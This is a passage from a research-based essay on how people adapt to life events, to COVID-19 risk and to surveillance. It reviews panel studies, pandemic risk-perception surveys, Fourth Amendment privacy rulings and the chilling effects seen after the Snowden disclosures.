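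The samples also shrink as people leave unemployment, remarry or stop answering the survey. Of 1,089 German men observed in their first year of unemployment, 337 were observed in a second year. In Britain the number of women observed fell from 675 in the first year to one after five years. Widows who remarry are no longer counted as widowed, so if the loneliest remarry soonest, those who remain will seem to have adapted well. The fixed effect removes differences in how satisfied people generally are, but not differences in how hard an event hits them. Clark and Georgellis think it likely that how people feel while unemployed predicts how soon they leave unemployment. They have no clear idea whether those who left quickly would have recovered more than those who stayed, if they had stayed unemployed too. Clark and colleagues can only guess at how people who stopped answering the survey adapted.

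People may also use the scale differently after an event. A man who loses the use of his legs may rate a life 8 that he would once have rated 6. Stevens raised the same objection to Helson, and the panels can't rule it out. But if people automatically readjusted the scale to whatever life they had, unemployed men should have done so too, and they didn't in five years.

Clark and Georgellis checked their result against a second measure, the General Health Questionnaire, which has twelve questions about strain, sleep, confidence and similar matters. The patterns were much the same, and they concluded that adaptation isn't an artefact of the life satisfaction question. But the questionnaire is a poor check on rescaling, because it asks people to compare themselves with how they usually feel. Someone who has been losing sleep for three years can truthfully answer "no more than usual", which is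 scored as a sign of health. Unemployed British men had lower scores for two years, but not in the third and fourth. Some of that recovery may be only a change in what they considered usual.

Even when the effect of an event really does fade, the cause may not be adaptation. VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events*, a column on the German study, suggests that marriage may simply be more fun in the first few years, before couples run out of things to say to each other. Similarly, a person who has learned to use a wheelchair well has a better life than in the first month, which is different from getting used to a life that is just as hard.

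### Conditions that people don't get used to

Apart from unemployment, disability is the clearest case of incomplete recovery, though researchers disagree about how much people recover. Lucas (2005) followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered very little. Those officially classed as fully disabled ended up 1.2 standard deviations below their earlier level. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) found considerable but incomplete recovery among disabled people in the British panel.

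Lucas found that people who lose their jobs don't, on average, fully recover their earlier life satisfaction, even after they find new jobs. He found the same for divorced people, which conflicts with both sets of results above.

Noise seems to belong on this list, although the evidence concerns annoyance, not life satisfaction. The residents near Weinstein's new highway didn't get used to it. Repeated questioning can't explain this, because the people he interviewed only once also complained more at the later date. *Community sensitivity to changes in aircraft noise exposure* reports interviews with residents of four neighbourhoods near Burbank Airport in California during four months when runway repairs made the aircraft noise rise and fall. Annoyance followed the current noise level, rising and falling by about as much as the change in noise would suggest. Four months is a short time,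 though, and a person can be annoyed by aircraft every day and still rate their life as highly as before.

When South Korea moved from a six-day to a five-day working week, men's well-being rose, and Rudolf and Kang (2011) found some evidence that the gain lasted.

People seem to adapt slowly to conditions that cause new trouble every day. The contrast between layoff and unemployment makes this plausible. The German estimates for layoffs hold current employment and income constant, so they isolate the effect of having been dismissed, which fades within two years. The effect of being unemployed lasts as long as the person is out of work. Highway noise also causes daily trouble by waking people each morning, and a disability does so by getting in the way of each errand. Extreme temperatures fit too, since they kept worsening people's mood on Twitter after people had stopped commenting on them.

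Widowhood doesn't fit so well, because the spouse is absent every day too. Perhaps widows can rebuild their lives around the absence, while unemployed people cannot because they are still looking for work and don't know when they will find it. Half a dozen events are too few to test this guess. Improvements don't follow a simple rule either, since the better houses in Latin America were as much a part of everyday life as the shorter week in South Korea.

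All these figures are averages, and individuals differ a great deal. Fujita and Diener (2005) compared Germans' life satisfaction in the first and last five years of a seventeen-year period. About a quarter had changed significantly, and 9% had changed by roughly two standard deviations or more. Boyce and Wood (2012) found that after disability, agreeable people's life satisfaction recovered faster and more completely than other people's. An average that returns to baseline after two years could therefore include many people who recovered within months and some who never did.

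## Panel surveys of perceived risk during COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers repeatedly asked the same people how likely they thought they were to catch the virus, or how badly it might harm them. The researchers could compare these judgments with official case counts, which show roughly how common the virus was at each date. No comparable outside record exists for life satisfaction. Because the virus came in waves, researchers could also see whether people who had lived with it for a year could still be alarmed when cases rose again.

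The most often cited pattern comes from a University of Southern California survey of Americans. Popular Science's *Why people cared less about catching COVID when it mattered most* reports that respondents' estimates of their own risk peaked in April 2020, fell quickly and then stayed fairly level for the next 11 months. Daily cases peaked at more than 300,000 on 8 January 2021, with no visible effect on the estimates. Official counts exaggerate how much cases rose between those dates, because tests were scarce in April 2020 and many infections went unrecorded.

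Wändi Bruine de Bruin, one of the researchers who run the survey, told Popular Science she thought the decline was partly because "people are getting used to coronavirus being around" and partly because they had seen that most people who caught it survived. Americans in January 2021 were calmer than the facts justified if they had mainly got used to the virus, but better informed than in April if they had mainly learned from what they had seen.

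### Getting used to a danger and learning about it

Habituation lowers people's concern even if they learn nothing new. Updating lowers it because they find out that the danger is smaller than they feared. Costa-Font, Rossello-Roig and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Perceptions and Protective Behaviors*, describe updating with a rule from Bayesian statistics. A person starts with an estimate p and then receives information that suggests a risk of q. The new estimate is an average of the two, weighted by how much evidence the person sees behind each:

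new estimate = (m × p + n × q) / (m + n)

Suppose that in April 2020 Rosa thinks an infected person of her age has a 10% chance of dying, but holds this belief only as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, one of them fatal. By January she has heard of another 190 infected people of her age, one of whom died. Her new estimate is two deaths in 200 cases, or 1%. Even if she is now three times as likely to catch the virus, her estimated chance of dying from it is 70% lower than it was in April, so she is right to worry less.

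This has the same form as the updating rule for a moving reference point, with a equal to n / (m + n). Both explanations can therefore produce a curve that falls quickly and then levels off, like the one in the American survey, so the shape of the curve doesn't favour either.

People's own precautions may also lower their estimates. Someone who took the danger seriously enough to work from home and stop seeing friends has a smaller chance of infection and may say so in a survey.

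The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for a new wave. People who have become used to the virus should react less to a second rise in cases than to an earlier rise of the same size. People who have learned about the virus should raise their estimate of their chance of catching it when cases rise, but may still expect little harm if they have been vaccinated or know that treatment has improved.

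### How far concern came back

Another American panel covered the same winter as the University of Southern California's survey and found the opposite. For *Americans' COVID-19 risk perceptions and risk perception predictors changed over time*, Johnson, Mayorga and Kim (2023) recruited 2,004 adults from an online pool at the end of February 2020 and surveyed them six times; 764 answered every time. The ratings run from 1 (no risk) to 6 (very high risk), and the case counts are cumulative.

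| Survey dates | US cases so far | Risk to self and family | Risk to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 February 2020 | 43 (on 2 March) | 2.57 | 3.71 |
| 27 April–6 May 2020 | 981,000 | 3.26 | 4.82 |
| 5–13 August 2020 | 4.7 million | 3.47 | 4.92 |
| 12–22 October 2020 | 7.6 million | 3.39 | 4.80 |
| 22 January–11 February 2021 | 24.5 million | 3.61 | 4.89 |
| 25 March–13 April 2021 | 29.8 million | 3.27 | 4.68 |

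People rated the risk to themselves and their families highest in January and February 2021. Part of the disagreement between the two panels may come from timing. Johnson and colleagues did not survey people between the end of February and the end of April, so they would have missed a brief peak early in April. The samples probably differ too. Half of this panel were Democrats and only 15% were Republicans, and the weights corrected for age, gender, education and ethnicity but not politics. Costa-Font and colleagues cite earlier work by Bruine de Bruin and others that found Democrats perceived more risk than other Americans.

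Even in this panel, people's concern followed the case counts only loosely. Most of the rise in concern came before May 2020. From then until January, the personal rating rose by about a third of a point, while recorded cases grew 25-fold.

Johnson and colleagues also asked respondents to rate the risk separately for people who took new precautions and for people who took none. The difference between the two ratings grew from 0.4 points in February 2020 to 0.9 a year later. People had come to think that precautions made more difference, so answers to a question that doesn't mention precautions probably reflect both how dangerous people think the virus is and how well protected they feel.

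A European panel allows a better test because it continued into the waves of 2021 and 2022. In *Understanding health risk perception*, Röpcke, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) analysed 82,052 answers from 11 rounds of the European COVID Survey between April 2020 and December 2022. Each round surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of seven countries (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom), with Spain added in June 2021. People rated their risk of catching the virus and the risk it posed to their health, each on a five-point scale from "no risk at all" to "very high risk".

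The table shows the odds of giving a higher rating in each quarter, compared with the spring of 2020. If 20 people in 100 rated their risk "high" or "very high" that spring, the odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.75 raises them to 0.44, or about 30 people in 100. Figures in brackets do not differ significantly from the spring of 2020.

| Quarter | Risk of catching the virus | Risk to own health |
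|---|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| July–September 2020 | 1.51 | 1.39 |
| October–December 2020 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| January–March 2021 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| April–June 2021 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| July–September 2021 | (1.06) | 1.11 |
| October–December 2021 | 1.74 | 1.29 |
| January–March 2022 | 1.72 | 1.10 |
| April–June 2022 | 1.18 | (0.94) |
| October–December 2022 | 1.16 | (0.95) |

By the summer of 2021, people's perceived risk of catching the virus had fallen back to its starting level. In the last quarter of that year, it rose almost exactly to its earlier peak. The perceived threat to their health recovered less than half of its earlier decline. In early 2022, that perceived threat was falling again while people still thought infection was likely.

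Simple habituation does not easily explain the rebound in the infection ratings, since people who had lived with the virus for a year and a half could still be as alarmed about catching it as ever. The separation between the two ratings fits better with people updating their judgments as the risks changed. Once most adults had been vaccinated, a new wave meant more infections but fewer deaths per infection, and people's answers changed accordingly.

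The match isn't perfect, though. The model holds constant whether people had been vaccinated or infected, how closely they followed the news and how much they trusted official information, so the quarterly figures leave out some of the reassurance people took from the vaccine. Many people also answered only some of the rounds, so changes in who took part could have affected the averages.

If perceived risk returns to its earlier peak during a much larger wave, people may still be reacting less to each case. Early in 2022, for example, people in Denmark rated their risk of infection lower than Italians did, although Danish infection rates were high. Röpcke and colleagues suggest that differences in attitudes to risk, access to health care or national protective measures may explain this. Habituation would weaken the reaction to each case, but so would a belief that each case matters less,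 if that belief affects how people answer a question about infection alone.

On a logarithmic scale, half of the late-2020 rise in perceived infection risk had gone within about five months. This five-month figure isn't a half-life in the sense used for bereavement or weather, because vaccination was spreading and infection numbers were changing at the time. The next wave reversed the whole decline within one quarter. The University of Southern California's survey showed no comparable recovery in the winter of 2020–21. The European survey began only in April 2020, so it can't show whether Europeans had been even more alarmed in March.

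### People who had caught the virus

If familiarity calms people, those who have had the disease should be calmer than those who haven't. *How personal experiences shaped risk judgments during COVID-19* (2024) examined this using 17 rounds of a German survey conducted between March 2020 and April 2022. The 15,015 participants were members of a shopping loyalty scheme, and 1,107 of them answered every round. Participants rated the risk that they or members of their family would catch the virus in future from 0 (very small) to 10 (very large).

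| Closest experience of an infection | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Had caught it themselves | 5.3 |
| A family member had caught it | 5.1 |
| A friend, colleague or neighbour had caught it | 4.6 |
| None of these | 3.8 |

In all 17 rounds, people who had caught the virus rated their risk higher than people who hadn't. So closer contact with a danger doesn't necessarily make people calmer, and public concern about AI has likewise risen as people have encountered it more often. But the survey comparison is mainly between different people, and a nurse or bus driver is more likely than a home worker both to have caught the virus and to expect to catch it again. The researchers don't know whether the people who had been infected judged their risk more or less accurately.

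The average risk rating followed only some changes in the pandemic, such as the lull in the summer of 2020. In the study's data, the rate of new infections in March 2022 was 63 times its average in the first three survey rounds, but people's ratings rose far less.

The overall average also hides a change in how many respondents had experience of the virus. The share with none, even through a neighbour, was about 66% in the first five rounds, 46% in the next ten and 17% in the last two. If each group had kept the average rating shown in the table, this change alone would have raised the overall average by roughly half a point. After allowing for experience, the researchers found a small decline in ratings over time. A survey that doesn't ask about experience could miss such a decline, because greater concern among newly infected people offsets the fall in concern among others.

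People aged 66 to 85 rated their risk of catching the virus lowest, perhaps because they took more precautions. But in 2020 and early 2021 they rated their risk of a life-threatening illness much higher than younger people did. That difference changed only when vaccines became widely available in the summer of 2021. The timing makes the change easier to attribute to learning than to a gradual loss of sensitivity, although four rounds of the survey left out the question about life-threatening illness.

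The study also counted mentions of the virus in German newspapers and news sites, and Google searches for it. Both were highest early in the pandemic. For most of the period, people rated their risk higher when coverage and searches were higher, but in the last two rounds, when infections were most common, coverage and searches fell to their lowest levels. People had largely stopped looking for news about the virus, though many still expected to catch it. In the weather study, Moore and colleagues similarly found that people commented less on unusual temperatures while the effect on their mood persisted.

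### Estimates and feelings

People can think a danger unlikely and still be afraid of it. Savadori and Lauriola (2022), in *Risk perceptions and COVID-19 protective behaviors*, measured perceived likelihood and feelings of risk separately in Italy. They questioned 538 people on 13 March 2020, four days after the national lockdown began, and again from 9 July, after the outbreak had subsided. Three questions asked how likely people thought they were to be infected, which the researchers call risk analysis, and seven asked about risk as a feeling.

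Between March and July, the likelihood estimates fell by 0.54 standard deviations and the feelings by 0.23. The difference between these declines was larger in a second version of the analysis with stricter assumptions. The Italians' general attitude to the virus, measured by four further questions about good or bad feelings, became slightly more negative.

People's estimates of how likely they were to be infected fell more than their fear did. If they had simply become used to the virus, one might expect fear to fall at least as much. The estimates were also the measure most likely to follow case numbers, and Savadori and Lauriola suggest that the lower number of infections mainly affected them. They interpret the rest of the pattern with a theory in which emotional reactions are always present, while deliberate reasoning becomes active when the situation demands it. In their data, feelings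 predicted protective behaviour in both March and July. Estimates of likelihood predicted social distancing in March but barely did so by July.

This study can't separate habituation from updating, because the danger had declined and the surveys ended before it returned in the autumn. The participants were also young (26 on average), and the virus was much less dangerous at their age. However, the study shows that feelings can change much more slowly than attention. Google searches for "coronavirus" in Italy in the week of the second survey were 9% of what they had been in the week of the first.

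### Pandemic fatigue

Some health authorities, including the World Health Organization, attributed falling compliance with health advice to "pandemic fatigue", a weariness with the advice itself. Critics replied that people might be complying less because they saw less danger or no longer trusted their governments. Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, tried to measure fatigue directly instead of inferring it from behaviour.

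Their scale has six statements, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three concern information, such as "I am sick of hearing about COVID-19". The other three concern behaviour, and cover feeling strained by the rules, being tired of restraining oneself to save the most vulnerable, and losing the spirit to fight the virus. The researchers used the scale in repeated surveys of new samples in Denmark and Germany, and in a Danish panel.

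After a period of little change in Germany, fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021 and then declined until September 2021. This pattern remained when the researchers controlled for cases, deaths, the reproduction rate of the virus and the strictness of the rules.

Fatigue is in one respect the opposite of habituation. Pandemic rules were also a changed condition, and people who were getting used to them should have found them easier to bear each month, but Danes and Germans found them harder to bear for about half a year. In this they resemble the residents near Weinstein's highway. Lilleholt and colleagues began measuring in October 2020, so their data don't show how people felt about the rules in the first months.

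People who trusted institutions more reported less fatigue, and trust was among the strongest correlates of fatigue in both countries. People who felt the virus was close and dangerous also reported less fatigue. But those who worried more about the pandemic's consequences, such as losing a loved one or a recession, reported more, so fatigue isn't simply a lack of concern.

What the scale predicts best is whether people keep themselves informed:

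| Behaviour, as people reported it | Denmark | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping informed about the pandemic | −0.47 | −0.52 |
| Physical distancing | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Hygiene | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Wearing masks | −0.10 | −0.17 |

The figures are regression coefficients adjusted only for time, and a negative figure means that more tired people did less. The strong link with information is partly built into the scale, since agreeing that you are sick of hearing about COVID-19 is almost the same as saying that you avoid news about it. The other links weakened when the researchers adjusted for trust, worry and perceived risk.

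Most of the links between fatigue and compliance came from differences between people. In the Danish panel, people who were generally more tired complied less. When someone became more tired than usual, the only detectable changes were slightly worse hygiene and slightly less attention to the news. Rising fatigue in the population therefore predicts only a small part of any fall in compliance.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers ran an online experiment and analysed answers from 1,584 Americans. One group wrote about things that had recently demotivated them from following health advice, another about things that had motivated them, and a third about ordinary events. The demotivated group scored higher on the fatigue scale than the motivated group (3.55 against 3.08) and had weaker intentions to follow the advice (5.65 against 5.94). The effect was small, and participants may have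 guessed what the researchers expected.

### What people did

Behaviour doesn't follow concern closely enough to be used as a measure of it. In the University of Southern California's survey of Americans, the share who said they were quarantining themselves fell from 55% in April 2020 to 13% about a year later. People may have become less concerned, but they may also have grown lonely or gone back to work.

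Petherick and colleagues (2021) found in surveys of 14 countries that mask wearing rose during 2020 while physical distancing fell. If people had just become indifferent to the virus, both should have fallen. Wearing a mask takes little effort and became a habit, whereas keeping away from friends and family remains unpleasant. Between March and July 2020, people in the Italian panel also distanced less but paid more attention to hygiene. Masks and disinfectant had been scarce in March, and by July many public places required people to use them.

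According to the German study, Petherick and colleagues also found that people over 60 followed the rules more closely at the start than younger people did, and that their compliance fell less over time. The older Germans who rated their risk of infection lowest may therefore have been the most careful, and a researcher who looked only at their ratings could wrongly conclude that they were complacent.

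Costa-Font and colleagues tested whether perceived risk affected several protective behaviours, including healthier eating, exercise and flu vaccination. They used an instrumental variable to try to isolate changes in perceived risk that don't come from people's behaviour. Perceived risk was correlated with several of the behaviours, but the only causal effect they found was an increase of about one percentage point in medical consultations by telephone or online.

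Nearly all these measures of protective behaviour are self-reported. People who have stopped thinking about distancing may misjudge how much they still do it. Lilleholt and colleagues say they can't be sure their scale predicts actual behaviour.

### Tests that could separate habituation from updating

Johnson and colleagues argued that if everyone was becoming familiar with the virus, people should have come to agree more about how dangerous it was. Instead, the standard deviation of personal risk ratings rose from 0.97 in February 2020 to about 1.2 by August and stayed there, which the researchers took as evidence against habituation.

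The test is weak because habituation doesn't have to make people's ratings more similar. If one person's rating falls from 6 to 5 and another's from 4 to 3, both have become less concerned, but the difference between them is unchanged. If some people habituate faster than others, the spread may even grow.

Their data contain a more direct test. In counties where cases were rising ever faster, people at first expressed more concern and dread than people elsewhere, but this difference shrank over the 14 months, as habituation predicts. However, one of the two questions behind the result asked how concerned people were that the virus would "spread to where you live". By the autumn of 2020 it had already spread almost everywhere, so local trends may no longer have been relevant to the question.

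Researchers can also separate the explanations by asking about other dangers at the same time. Costa-Font and colleagues did this with two American samples, one from 2020 and one from May 2023. People estimated, from 0 to 100, their risk of catching COVID-19, catching flu and getting food poisoning in the next 12 months. Their estimates for COVID-19 were lower in 2023, while those for flu and food poisoning had barely changed, though the flu estimates may have risen slightly. So people had not become less sensitive to the risk of illness in general.

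The result doesn't show whether respondents had become used to COVID-19 in particular or had learned about it. The question was about infection, not its consequences, and the virus was still circulating in 2023 after most restrictions had ended. The yearly chance of infection had probably not fallen much since 2020, so learning about vaccines and treatment doesn't obviously justify a lower answer. People may have answered as if the question were about falling seriously ill. The study was also a repeated cross-section, which surveys different people each time, and the working paper's results are preliminary.

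Studies of earlier dangers have the same difficulty. Johnson and colleagues describe a survey of people in French Guiana during an epidemic of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. Over three months, people's estimates of their own risk fell before the number of cases did, except among those who had taken up a protective behaviour. That timing makes the decline one of the clearer signs of habituation. Lima (2004) surveyed people living near a new waste incinerator eight times over five years, and those closest to it came to see less risk. But they may simply have learned from five years without an accident.

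A cleaner test would be to ask people how likely they think they are to be infected, how many of 1,000 infected people their age they think would die, and how worried they are. If worry falls among people whose two estimates haven't changed, they have become used to the danger. None of the studies above reports that comparison. The Italian study came closest, and its participants' estimates fell more than their feelings did.

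## Surveys, behaviour and court rulings on privacy

In the United States, the legality of a kind of surveillance can depend on whether people regard it as normal. If a court finds that people don't expect privacy in some place or some kind of record, the police may search it without a warrant. Legal scholars have worried since the 1970s that people will get used to surveillance and so lose their protection against it, but for decades they had almost no data on whether this happens or how fast.

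### The circularity problem

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth to record a gambler's calls. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the agents never entered the booth. Justice John Marshall Harlan added a test that later courts adopted, under which surveillance is a search if the person has shown an actual expectation of privacy and society is prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. The police need a warrant for a search unless one of a few exceptions applies, but they don't need one for surveillance that fails this test.

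Suppose the police in a city put microphones on street lamps that pick up conversations in nearby gardens, and residents' surprise at this halves every three years. In the first year, a man incriminated by one of these conversations can truthfully say that nobody expected the police to be listening. After nine years, only an eighth of the surprise is left, and a court may decide that people in that city no longer expect privacy in their gardens. The microphones would then be lawful because the police had left them up long enough for residents to get used to them.

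Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, trace this worry to two judgments of the late 1970s. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Supreme Court reasoned that it would be circular to call an expectation legitimate just because earlier Fourth Amendment cases had protected it. It told judges to look instead to sources such as property law or society's understandings. A year later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the justices considered whether the government could change those understandings, for example by announcing on national television that it would enter homes without warrants. If people then stopped expecting privacy at home, the justices wrote, judges should ask what people were entitled to expect rather than what they had come to expect.

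In *Smith*, police without a warrant recorded the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled. The Court allowed this because it doubted that people expect such numbers to stay private. According to the National Constitution Center's *Administering the Fourth Amendment in the Digital Age*, Justice Harry Blackmun considered influences that would lower callers' expectations of privacy but none that would support them. Kugler and Strahilevitz observe that when the justices rely on public expectations, they always use educated guesses instead of data. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025), who studied how lawyers and judges use empirical research in privacy cases, found that few courts have embraced it. A ruling therefore shows what judges think the public regards as normal, and they may be wrong.

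The circularity problem has led some critics to reject the test. In 2007 the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky complained that the government could apparently deny people privacy just by telling them in advance not to expect any. Yet Chemerinsky (2025) defends the *Katz* approach, because some of the justices would replace it with a test of whether the government has infringed someone's property rights. He fears this would give people less protection against new technology, which can often collect information without touching anyone's property.

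### Expectations before and after a landmark ruling

Kugler and Strahilevitz tested whether public expectations follow the law. In *Riley v. California*, decided on 25 June 2014, the Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search the mobile phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was clear, surprising and heavily covered in the news, so it was as likely as any Fourth Amendment case to change people's expectations.

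The researchers surveyed a new sample of American adults on four occasions. They described an arrest and a list of possible searches, and asked whether the person under arrest would reasonably expect the police to carry out each one and whether the police would need a warrant. Eight searches involved a phone, such as reading its text messages. Another eight, such as opening a backpack, were physical searches that the ruling didn't affect. In separate questions, people rated whether other kinds of surveillance would violate reasonable expectations of privacy. On all the five-point scales below, a higher number means people expected more privacy.

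| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Had heard of the ruling | – | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Phone searches: expected privacy (1–5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches: share thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches: expected privacy (1–5) | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
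| Police turn on a suspect's webcam (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| Police use facial recognition at a sports event (1–5) | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| Police get emails from an internet provider (1–5) | – | 3.26 | 2.96 | 3.07 |

A week after the ruling, people's expectation of privacy in their phones had risen by 0.21 points. The whole increase came from those who had heard of the ruling, who averaged 3.19, compared with 2.88 for those who hadn't. After a year, the increase had disappeared. Nobody measured expectations in between, so the exact half-life is unknown. But given sampling error, at most about a third of the increase could have survived the eleven months between the second and third surveys, which implies a half-life of about seven months or less.

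This half-life describes how quickly people forgot a piece of news, not how quickly they adapted to a new condition. If people had adapted to the new rule, their expectations would have stayed higher or kept rising, but they returned to their earlier level. That makes sense, because the ruling changed nothing in most people's daily lives. Most Americans have never been arrested, and television was the most common source for those who had heard of the case. Kugler and Strahilevitz think that people who respected the Court changed their answers because the Court had made the decision, without thinking much about its content. This would also explain why they didn't apply the ruling to similar cases, such as tracking a car by GPS.

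At the end of each survey after the ruling, the researchers explained what the Court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among people who hadn't heard of the ruling, the expectation of privacy rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the increase that the ruling had produced. Kugler and Strahilevitz suspect that people were repeating what they had just been told. An experiment that informs people and questions them a minute later can therefore greatly overstate how much the same news would change public opinion.

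*Riley* gave people more privacy, while the circularity problem concerns people who lose it, and they might react differently to a loss. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their surveys could have missed a slower change, in which people notice over decades how the police behave and adjust to it, even if they never hear about a ruling. But they argue that the public does not see most searches, and people cannot get used to something they never encounter. They cite a 1993 survey in which people still thought it highly intrusive for the police to use informants and examine bank records, although courts had allowed both for many years.

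That reply applies only to hidden surveillance. Cameras, airport scanners and facial recognition gates are visible, so people have plenty of opportunity to get used to them. Three survey results suggest that they do. Between 2014 and 2016, people became less likely to think that facial recognition, remotely activated webcams or access to emails would violate expectations of privacy. Kugler and Strahilevitz mention these declines mainly to show that *Riley* didn't cause them. The webcam rating fell by 0.28 points in just over two years, more than the ruling had raised the phone rating. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach the middle of the scale almost eight years after the first survey.

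But ratings of five other kinds of surveillance, including park cameras and phone location records, didn't change significantly. Few people have had the police switch on their webcam, so personal experience can't easily explain why the webcam rating fell and the park camera rating didn't. The declines may reflect what people had seen in the news or on television. The last survey also included more people without a high school diploma, although the researchers controlled for education.

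Kugler and Strahilevitz argue that a slow shift in expectations wouldn't undermine the *Katz* test. Judges could still use surveys to find out what people expect, as long as the answers didn't change while a case was in court. They add that it is to the public's credit if expectations follow changing realities over decades. Their argument shows that the test can stay coherent, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears losing privacy gradually, because an accurate survey would record each step of that loss and the courts would then confirm it.

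### Refusing to answer and hiding profiles

What people disclose about themselves is another measure, and the longest series show them becoming more guarded. Goldfarb and Tucker (2012), in *Shifts in Privacy Concerns*, analysed more than three million responses to online surveys that a market research company ran between 2001 and 2008. The surveys asked people their income and let them answer "Prefer not to say". About one person in seven chose this option, while fewer than one in 200 refused any of the other questions about themselves. After the researchers controlled for age, gender, location and other factors, refusals rose by 1.3 percentage points a year, or about nine points over the period.

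Before the income question, people answered questions about products ranging from health insurance to detergent. In 2001, people were 2.4 points more likely to refuse to give their income after questions about health or money than after questions about subjects such as groceries or films. This gap narrowed by about a third of a point a year, a rate that would close it in about eight years. Goldfarb and Tucker conclude that people had begun to treat ordinary contexts as private too, and that this accounts for about a quarter of the rise in refusals.

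People widened their idea of an intrusion as companies collected more data, which is the opposite of what the laboratory results would suggest. In the laboratory, people narrowed their idea of blue when blue dots became more common. Perhaps the results differ because each new intrusion taught people something about what companies could do with their answers, while seeing another blue dot taught them nothing about dots.

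Goldfarb and Tucker can't rule out that some of the rise came from changes in who was online and who answered surveys. Dallman and Totty (2025) avoid part of this problem by using the Current Population Survey, a government survey that samples households whether or not they are online. Broadband reached American counties at different times, and more people refused to take part in the survey as soon as their county got broadband. Dallman and Totty estimate that broadband explains nearly all of the rise in refusals from 1995 to 2008. Households that did take part also skipped more questions that would reveal private information.

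These surveys questioned different people over time, whereas *Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) followed the same 5,076 members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network, most of whom were undergraduates in 2005. The researchers visited the members' profiles seven times from an account that belonged to the network but had no friends, so they saw what a stranger at the university could see.

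| Visible to a stranger in the network | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 86% | 65% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| High school | 86% | 61% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 61% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 45% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Phone number | 34% | 13% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The share of members who showed strangers their date of birth halved in about three years. Members may have become more concerned about privacy, but Facebook had also added finer privacy controls and opened the site to people outside universities, including parents and employers. The number of profiles the researchers found in the Carnegie Mellon network more than doubled between 2005 and 2009, so a profile open to the network had a much larger audience.

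The trend then reversed for some items. Between the visits of October 2009 and November 2010, the share of members who showed their hometown more than doubled, and the share who showed their favourite music rose from 14% to 37%. Facebook had redesigned its privacy settings in December 2009 and introduced public pages for people's interests in April 2010. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the new settings had overridden choices users had already made. Stutzman and colleagues attribute the reversal to these changes because it affected only some items, while dates of birth and political views became even less visible. Someone with only the figures for 2009 and 2011 might have concluded that members were getting used to exposure.

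While members hid more from strangers, they shared more with their friends. Stutzman and colleagues have only qualitative evidence for this, but they point out that whatever members told their friends also reached Facebook, often outside apps, and indirectly advertisers. They suggest that detailed controls over which users can see a post may make people feel in control and distract them from the company. Many members were hardly aware of the company's surveillance, so they may never have got used to it in the sense of noticing it and then ceasing to mind.

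### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that revealed how much internet and telephone data the agency collected. The surveillance had been going on for years, but the public now knew more about it, and the date was precise enough for researchers to compare behaviour before and after.

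In *Chilling Effects*, Penney counted the monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He wanted to know whether fear of surveillance would make people avoid these articles, although reading them is legal. Citizen Lab, where he was a fellow, reports in its summary, *Chilling Effects* (2016), that views fell by nearly 30% after the disclosures. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* puts the immediate drop at 20% when the article on Hamas, whose readership was unusual, is left out.

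Readers may also have stayed away for other reasons. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and overall traffic to Wikipedia may have been falling. Two comparisons make these explanations less likely. The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that views of articles about US security forces fell much less, and that views fell most for the subjects that people in a separate survey considered especially sensitive. The Standard, under the same headline, reports that monthly views had risen from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before the disclosures.

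The decline lasted well beyond the first shock. Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* quotes Penney's suggestion that it was long-term and "possibly even permanent". If readers had got used to the idea of NSA surveillance, reading should have started to recover. But the data end fourteen months after the disclosures, so they can't rule out a slower recovery, since people take about five years to get used to unusual temperatures.

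Searches on Google changed less. According to an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared search volumes for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013. People became less likely to search for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. The Express Tribune mentions earlier research that found a 5% drop in Google searches for sensitive terms immediately after the disclosures.

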